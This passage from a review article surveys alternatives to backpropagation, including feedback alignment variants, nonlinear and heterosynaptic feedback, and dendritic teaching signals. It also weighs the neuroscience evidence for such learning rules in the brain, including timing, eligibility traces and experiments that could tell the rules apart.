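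Two other methods restrict the feedback to a few directions. *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback* (Hanut and Kadmon, 2025) trains low-rank feedback matrices with a local rule, so that each layer receives only a few independent error signals. One version passes these signals back through the layers, and another sends them directly to each layer. The method matches backpropagation's performance on convolutional networks and vision Transformers, and the paper finds that the number of signals should grow with the task, not with the size of the network. This result qualifies Boeshertz and colleagues' account of rank collapse, because it shows that having few directions is no obstacle if training chooses them well. It fits their finding that keeping only the strongest few directions in each update hardly harms backpropagation, but does harm feedback alignment. *Feedback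 Alignment Meets Low-Rank Manifolds* builds its feedback from the main directions of the forward weights, and reduces the angle to the true gradient by 40 to 45° compared with direct feedback alignment. Caillon and colleagues criticise this method for relying on five separate local losses.

### Feedback that depends on the input

The direct methods above use the same matrix for every image. Lin and colleagues avoid this by using the derivatives of the small nonlinear networks mentioned earlier as feedback. In the full method, each small network has two layers and trains on the correct labels with the same loss as the main network, but its gradients don't reach the main network.

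They tested the method on a ResNet-32 split into sixteen modules (the first layer and fifteen residual blocks), with backpropagation only inside each module. For comparison, they also trained the whole network with ordinary backpropagation. The last column gives the backward computation time per step, which for the direct methods is the time of the slowest layer.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Backward time |
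|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 92.2% | 68.0% | 3.45 ms |
| Direct feedback alignment | 60.6% | 15.2% | 0.24 ms |
| Direct Kolen–Pollack | 51.0% | 18.6% | 0.37 ms |
| FDFA | 77.4% | 48.5% | 1.11 ms |
| Nonlinear feedback | 81.5% | 50.5% | 0.78 ms |

FDFA and nonlinear feedback are two points apart on CIFAR-100, and both are more than 17 points behind backpropagation. A second group getting FDFA to work this well is useful because Caillon and colleagues had questioned whether its published results were reproducible.

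Training accounted for more of the method's advantage than nonlinearity did in Lin and colleagues' controls, although they attribute the advantage to nonlinearity. With four modules on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 27.2% with fixed random matrices, 46.6% with trained small networks that had no nonlinearity, and 55.4% with trained nonlinear networks. The trained linear networks therefore achieved more than two thirds of the total gain. Random, untrained nonlinear networks also helped, reaching 40.1%, but random linear ones, which amount to another fixed matrix, reached 37.8%. Most of the gain from random networks therefore did not come from feedback that varies between images. It may come from the pooling that Lin and colleagues apply before the small networks, which gives neighbouring positions in an image related signals.

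Making the small networks deeper improved their feedback. When each had four layers, accuracy in the four-module setting rose to 59.4%, but the backward computation took 4.87 milliseconds. This was longer than backpropagation took, which removed the reason for using the small networks.

On ImageNet, with networks split into three modules, nonlinear feedback reached 61.3% accuracy with ResNet-32 and 66.3% with ViT-Tiny. These results were seven to eight points below backpropagation and far above direct feedback alignment, but with modules this large, much of the training still relies on backpropagation within each module. On CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny with nonlinear feedback reached 91.2% with five modules and 77.9% with thirteen, compared with 92.3% for backpropagation.

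Nonlinear feedback improves the angle to the true gradient but doesn't recover the gradient itself, and it isn't local at the level of synapses. Each small network learns by backpropagation, and its derivatives use its own transposed weights, so weight transport returns on a small scale. Because the small networks learn to predict the labels, they are also much like the local classifiers that other methods attach to hidden layers, except that the error passing through them comes from the real output instead of their own. A control that used their own errors would show how much the global error contributes. The nearest comparison is with a method that trains each layer on local losses. It reached 76.1% on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, against 78.6% for nonlinear feedback.

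### When both pathways learn

The methods above are specific designs. In *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025) claim that almost any circuit can learn by gradient descent if its neurons receive two signals through two sets of synapses and each set learns from the signal the other delivers. This learning is heterosynaptic, meaning that activity at one set of synapses changes another.

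Let a group of neurons have activity p = Wh when an input arrives, and let it later receive the feedback signal Vs, where s is the activity of the feedback neurons and V holds the feedback weights. The rules are

ΔW = η (Vs) hᵀ − γW

ΔV = η p sᵀ − γV

The main theorem concerns any input for which V has stopped changing. With η set to 1, psᵀ = γV for that input. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to p, and multiply both sides by gᵀ. This gives s = φVᵀg with φ = γ/(g·p), and the teaching signal is

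Vs = φ VVᵀg

VVᵀ is positive semidefinite, so multiplying g by it never turns g by more than 90°. The neurons therefore move down the loss if φ is negative and up if φ is positive.

This proves less than the title suggests. The derivation uses no property of the loss, so it holds for every loss. Putting V = psᵀ/γ back into the teaching signal gives Vs = (|s|²/γ)p, which is the neurons' activity multiplied by a positive number. For example, if p = (2, 1), s = 1 and γ = 1, the teaching signal is (2, 1). Under the theorem, this signal counts as gradient descent whether the gradient g is (−1, 0) or (−0.8, 0.6). The signal lowers the loss only when stronger activity would, meaning g·p is negative. Ziyin and colleagues observe that the update looks like Hebbian learning at such a point.

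In training, V is more likely to be stable on average over many inputs than for each input, and the algebra doesn't hold for averages because g·p differs between inputs. Ziyin and colleagues reply that the condition needs to hold only approximately and only for some inputs, while the others contribute noise that cancels. They base this on simulations and have not proved it.

Their other theorems concern the sign of φ. In a ReLU network without biases, g·p has the same value at every layer, so either all layers descend or all ascend. For any feedforward architecture, one can divide the neurons into overlapping groups that share one sign. Another theorem shows that the signs can come to agree on their own when both W and V are stable, but it requires an altered learning rule and an assumption that Ziyin and colleagues call rather strong. One group of neurons, which receives the output error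 directly, then has to set the overall sign.

The simulations are better evidence that such circuits learn. Ziyin and colleagues trained 100 networks with four hidden layers, each with a random 70% of the allowed connections. The signs differed between layers at the start and agreed in every network after training. Another network used neurons whose output rises in steps. Their slope is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation can train only the last layer. This network still learned, and it came close to its best accuracy with about four steps per unit of input. Ziyin and colleagues leave open whether stability is necessary and which wirings learn best.

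Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cortical Motif for Learning with Vectorized Errors*, study one such circuit, which learns four sets of weights: the forward weights, the feedback weights, and the connections between the two pathways in each direction. The pathways can have different widths, so the circuit doesn't need the one-to-one pairing of Kolen–Pollack learning. Their theorem states that the forward updates approximate gradient descent multiplied by a learned positive semidefinite matrix. But it assumes that the feedback activity is already a stable linear transformation of backpropagation's signal, which is most of what one would want to prove. In the experiments, freezing the connections from the feedback pathway to the forward one hurt performance most. With all four sets learning, the circuit reached 51.9% on CIFAR-10, against 50.4% for backpropagation and 47.9% for feedback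 alignment, which uses fixed random feedback. Because feedback alignment already comes within three points of backpropagation, this task is too easy to test whether training both pathways would help a deep network.

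## What is known about such rules in the brain

Neuroscientists do not know which learning rule synapses in the brain follow. Bredenberg and Savin describe rapid growth in the number of theories but relatively little experimental confirmation. We can still ask what a brain would need to use the rules above, and look for evidence that real brains have it.

### Keeping the teaching signal apart from the input

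In *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time* (2019), the mean squared error of a recurrent network of spiking neurons rose about tenfold when a single global signal replaced the neuron-specific teaching signals.

A neuron has to keep its teaching signal separate from its ordinary input, or the correction gets mixed up with the activity it is meant to correct. Separate error neurons could carry the signal, but Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, raise two objections. First, there is no evidence that the cortex pairs each neuron with its own error neuron. Second, an error can be negative but a firing rate can't, so an error neuron would have to signal the error's sign by firing above or below a baseline, and noise would keep flipping that sign as the error approached zero.

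Their alternative uses the shape of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Sensory input arrives mostly at the basal dendrites, near the cell body. Feedback from higher areas arrives mostly at the far end of the apical dendrites, which are electrically remote from the cell body. In the model, fixed random weights B carry the output neurons' activity to the apical dendrites, and learning has two phases of roughly 50 to 60 milliseconds each:

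1. The network sees an image. At the end of the phase, each hidden neuron averages its recent apical voltage and turns it into one number, modelled on the "plateau potentials" that real apical dendrites produce.
2. The image stays on, and an extra current forces the correct output neuron to fire at its maximum rate and silences the others. Each hidden neuron then computes a second plateau.

The teaching signal is the second plateau minus the first. Since B is the same in both phases, the difference depends only on how far the output had to move, so it is roughly B times the error. It can be negative even though both plateaus are positive.

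On handwritten digits, a network without hidden layers misclassified 8.3% of the test images. The error fell to 4.1% with one hidden layer and 3.2% with two, but more layers brought no significant improvement. Both hidden layers received feedback directly from the output, as in DFA. During the first pass through the data, the forward weights came to approximately undo the feedback weights, as Lillicrap and colleagues had found in linear networks.

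The model still relies on a teaching current at the output, and Guerguiev and colleagues say it is unknown whether the brain has one. The model also needs something to time the plateaus relative to that current.

### Recordings from dendrites

To test for such signals in an animal, an experimenter has to know which neurons should become more active and which less. This is normally impossible, because nobody knows how a single neuron contributes to behaviour. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) chose each neuron's contribution themselves. Six mice learned to rotate a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle using only the activity of eight to ten neurons in the cortex. Half of these neurons (P+) turned the pattern towards the target when active, and the other half (P−) turned it away.

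The researchers measured calcium signals, which track activity, near each neuron's cell body and in its apical dendrite. The two signals usually rise together, so the researchers fitted a line that predicts the dendritic signal from the one near the cell body. Any difference from the line reflects input that the dendrite receives on its own.

In all six mice, these differences had opposite patterns in the two groups. Relative to prediction, P+ dendrites were more active when the error was falling than when it was rising, and P− dendrites were more active when it was rising. The pattern remained in neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both periods. A single reward signal sent to every neuron would have affected both groups in the same way.

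To test whether learning depends on these signals, the researchers activated inhibitory neurons that suppress the apical dendrites. The opposite patterns disappeared and learning suffered. But the recorded neurons also became active less often in general, so the poorer learning might not come from the loss of the teaching signal. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, Mark Harnett, whose laboratory ran the study, describes it as the first biological evidence of learning from neuron-specific signals in the cortex. *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

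Francioni and colleagues' findings on dendritic signals are the best evidence so far that cortical neurons receive individual feedback, but they don't identify a learning rule. The signals followed the rate at which the error changed, whereas backpropagation would send the error itself. Francioni and colleagues also leave open whether the signals change synapses or only help control activity from moment to moment.

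Feedback that adapts would fit this result better than fixed random feedback, which would not obviously produce it. The experimenters decided how the neurons moved the pattern, so those "forward weights" could not change to align with the feedback, and random feedback weights would have had signs unrelated to a neuron's group. A simpler explanation may be that neurons that are active together share dendritic input. Neighbouring neurons that had no role in the task, but whose activity was correlated with one group, showed that group's dendritic pattern.

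### Timing

The simulations in earlier sections compute the output, then the error, then the weight changes. In a brain all three happen at once, and signals take time to travel. Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025), in *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?*, model this with equations in which activity and weights change continuously:

dW/dt = (Be) hᵀ / τ_plas − W / τ_dec

Here h is the activity of the layer below and e is the error that reaches the layer. The constants τ_plas and τ_dec set how slowly the weights learn and decay, and τ_prop sets how quickly neurons respond to their input. B learns by a matching rule, so despite the paper's title, the model is closer to Kolen–Pollack learning than to feedback alignment with fixed weights.

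A weight changes usefully only while the input and its own error are both present. If each lasts for a time T and the error arrives late or early by Δ, the useful change is proportional to

T − |Δ|

and is zero when the delay is as long as the input. With an input of 100 milliseconds and a delay of 25, three quarters of the change is useful. During the remaining quarter, the synapse combines one input with the error from another.

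Simulations on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels were consistent with this. Each input lasted between 10 and 250 milliseconds, and each layer received the output error directly. Accuracy was about 70% when the delayed error partly overlapped the input, and about 10% (chance) once the delay was as long as the input.

Learning is less tolerant of delay when the error is sent back layer by layer, because the delays add up. On a task of separating two concentric rings of points, networks with more hidden layers needed longer inputs and tolerated only shorter delays. If each layer added 10 milliseconds in each direction, the lowest layer of a ten-layer network would receive its error about 200 milliseconds after its input, by which time a brief input would be gone.

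Bacvanski and colleagues also fixed the input at 50 milliseconds and varied the constants. Learning was unstable when τ_plas was close to 50 milliseconds and reliable above about 2 seconds. They conclude that synapses need a plasticity window lasting seconds, which falls within the measured range of roughly 0.3 to 10 seconds. The equation does not support this conclusion well. It divides the weight change by τ_plas, so a small τ_plas is equivalent to a high learning rate, which would also make training unstable if it were too high. The equation also has no term that stores recent input for a time τ_plas.

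Real synapses seem to keep a record of recent activity. Activity leaves a short-lived chemical trace, and a signal that arrives later can turn the trace into a lasting change. An error signal could therefore still change a synapse if it arrived shortly after the activity, but not if it arrived before. Bacvanski and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats early and late errors alike.

The tests were also easy. A linear classifier gets over 89% on the shrunken digits, and the network with two hidden layers got 89.2%. On the rings, a linear classifier gets 75%, while the networks reached 95 to 97%. The hidden layers were therefore useful on the rings, but without a baseline whose hidden layers were frozen, we can't tell whether they learned.

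### Learning over time

Much of the brain is recurrent, so a synapse can affect behaviour long after it was active. The standard way to train recurrent networks is backpropagation through time, which treats each moment as another layer and sends the error back through all of them. Al Mubasher and Awad note that this needs a complete, ordered record of past activity, which brains don't appear to store and replay.

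Local rules replace the record with an eligibility trace, a running memory at each synapse of how it has recently influenced the neuron it feeds into. When a teaching signal arrives, the weight changes by the product of the signal and the trace. The trace omits influence that travels through other neurons. For example, if neuron 1 excites neuron 2 a moment later, and only neuron 2 connects to the output, the true gradient assigns credit to the synapses onto neuron 1. A rule that sends the output error back through the output weights alone gives them none, because neuron 1 has no output weight.

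How much this matters depends on the task. In *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026), updates from a local rule called e-prop had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the exact gradient for the recurrent weights. The network learned to imitate an expert controller, which supplied a target at every step, so the rule probably had little need to assign credit to much earlier activity.

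In a harder task, the network must remember one signal across a delay and combine it with another. *Local credit assignment through short-term synaptic states in spiking networks* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.56 for e-prop, where chance is 0.5, and 0.99 for backpropagation through time. Synapses in these networks grew temporarily stronger with use, and a version of e-prop that accounts for these changes reached 0.96. Ordinary e-prop reached 0.94 when the networks instead had adaptive thresholds in half their neurons, so what a local rule can learn depends on where the network stores its memory.

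Local rules may generalise less well even when they fit the training data. *Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) compared three local rules with backpropagation through time on three tasks: recognising digits presented as a sequence, generating a pattern, and comparing two stimuli separated by a delay. Training accuracy was mostly similar, but the gap between training and test accuracy was larger and more variable with the local rules.

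Liu and colleagues trace this to the curvature of the loss. The local rule's version of the gradient can be written as ρg + r, where g is the true gradient and r is perpendicular to it. Near a minimum with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so training settles there only if λ is below 2/η. If r doesn't point along the sharply curved directions, the local rule moves only ρ times as far, and the limit rises to 2/(ρη). The paper's bounds omit the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the comparison. They measured ρ between 0.02 and 0.3, so the local rules could settle in minima 3 to 50 times as sharp as gradient descent could. Sharp minima tend to generalise worse, because a small shift in the loss raises the error more.

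The experiments support this. When Liu and colleagues shrank the steps of backpropagation through time by the factor ρ, training ended in similarly sharp regions and the network also generalised worse. Raising the local rule's learning rate did not solve the problem, because r grew as well and training became numerically unstable. Starting with a high learning rate and then lowering it may help. The bound allows training to end in sharp minima but does not guarantee that it will, and Liu and colleagues describe the link between curvature and generalisation as messy.

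### Does plasticity approximate a gradient?

Blake Richards and Konrad Kording argued in *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients* (2023) that the search for useful plasticity has been, at least implicitly, a search for approximate gradients, because small synaptic changes improve performance only if they correlate with the gradient of some measure of performance. Known mechanisms fit this to some extent. For example, Hebbian plasticity changes only synapses whose sending neuron was active, and so does a gradient step.

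The argument is correct, but it restates the 90° condition, so it applies to any rule that improves performance through small changes. In this sense, "approximates a gradient" means little more than "improves performance". The same is true of the theorem that effective rules are natural gradient descent under some metric. The more substantial claim is that neurons receive signals that estimate their own effect on a particular objective.

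The case against that claim starts from the variety of plasticity that experimenters have measured. Some forms depend on two connected neurons being active together, some on the order of their spikes and some on dopamine. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a mechanism that works over longer timescales than Hebbian learning. The changes from a single experience may be too large for an argument that assumes small steps. Inhibitory neurons may also add curl terms, which the gradient of a loss cannot contain.

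Even if one mechanism were shown to be gradient-like, we would still know little about the others. But the variety of mechanisms doesn't by itself refute the gradient view, since different mechanisms could supply different factors of one update, such as the presynaptic activity and the teaching signal.

*Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* reports that gradient descent in a network model predicted how a visual area in monkeys changed after object training. This doesn't show that the brain uses gradient descent, because any rule that finds a similar solution would lead to similar predictions. The paper presents gradient descent as a standard for how a system should adapt and cautions that the brain may use something else.

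### Why resemblance to recordings is weak evidence

Some researchers compare trained networks with neural recordings and favour the learning rule whose network looks more like the brain. Lin and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a decision task and compared them with recordings from the prefrontal cortex. At high accuracy, networks trained with their nonlinear feedback were more similar to the recordings than networks trained by backpropagation through time, but both became more similar as their accuracy improved. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) likewise suggests that higher accuracy may itself increase similarity, in which case a comparison between rules partly measures how well each network was trained.

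*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) shows how fragile such comparisons can be. The study measured how differently a network responds to each pair of images, measured the same differences in human brain scans, and correlated the two sets. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, an untrained network scored 0.053, a network trained with backpropagation 0.022, and one trained with feedback alignment 0.009. A model that described each image by its brightness alone scored 0.054.

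The ranking also depended on the analysis. The untrained network's lead over backpropagation disappeared when the images had the same resolution as in training. According to a later revision note, backpropagation ranked slightly higher after standardising the networks' activity. In a higher visual area, the networks trained with different rules did not differ significantly from one another, even though backpropagation classified 75.0% of test images correctly and feedback alignment 38.8%.

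### Experiments that could separate the rules

Changes in neural activity during learning are more informative. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, 2022) uses them to distinguish rules that have a teaching signal from reinforcement learning. A rule with a teaching signal needs an estimate of how neurons affect behaviour, and because that estimate will be imperfect, the updates are biased in a consistent direction away from the true gradient. Reinforcement learning needs no such estimate and tends to follow the gradient on average, though noisily. With a brain-computer interface, the experimenter knows the true effect of each neuron and can check for the bias. In simulations of a cursor-control task, this check distinguished the rules using only data that an experimenter could plausibly collect.

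A further test could swap the two groups of neurons in Francioni and colleagues' task after the mice have learned it. Exact backpropagation would reverse the dendritic signals immediately, learned feedback would reverse them gradually, and fixed feedback would keep sending the old, now incorrect, signs. The experiment would also have to measure synaptic strengths to connect the signals to a learning rule, because activity can change even when the synapses do not.
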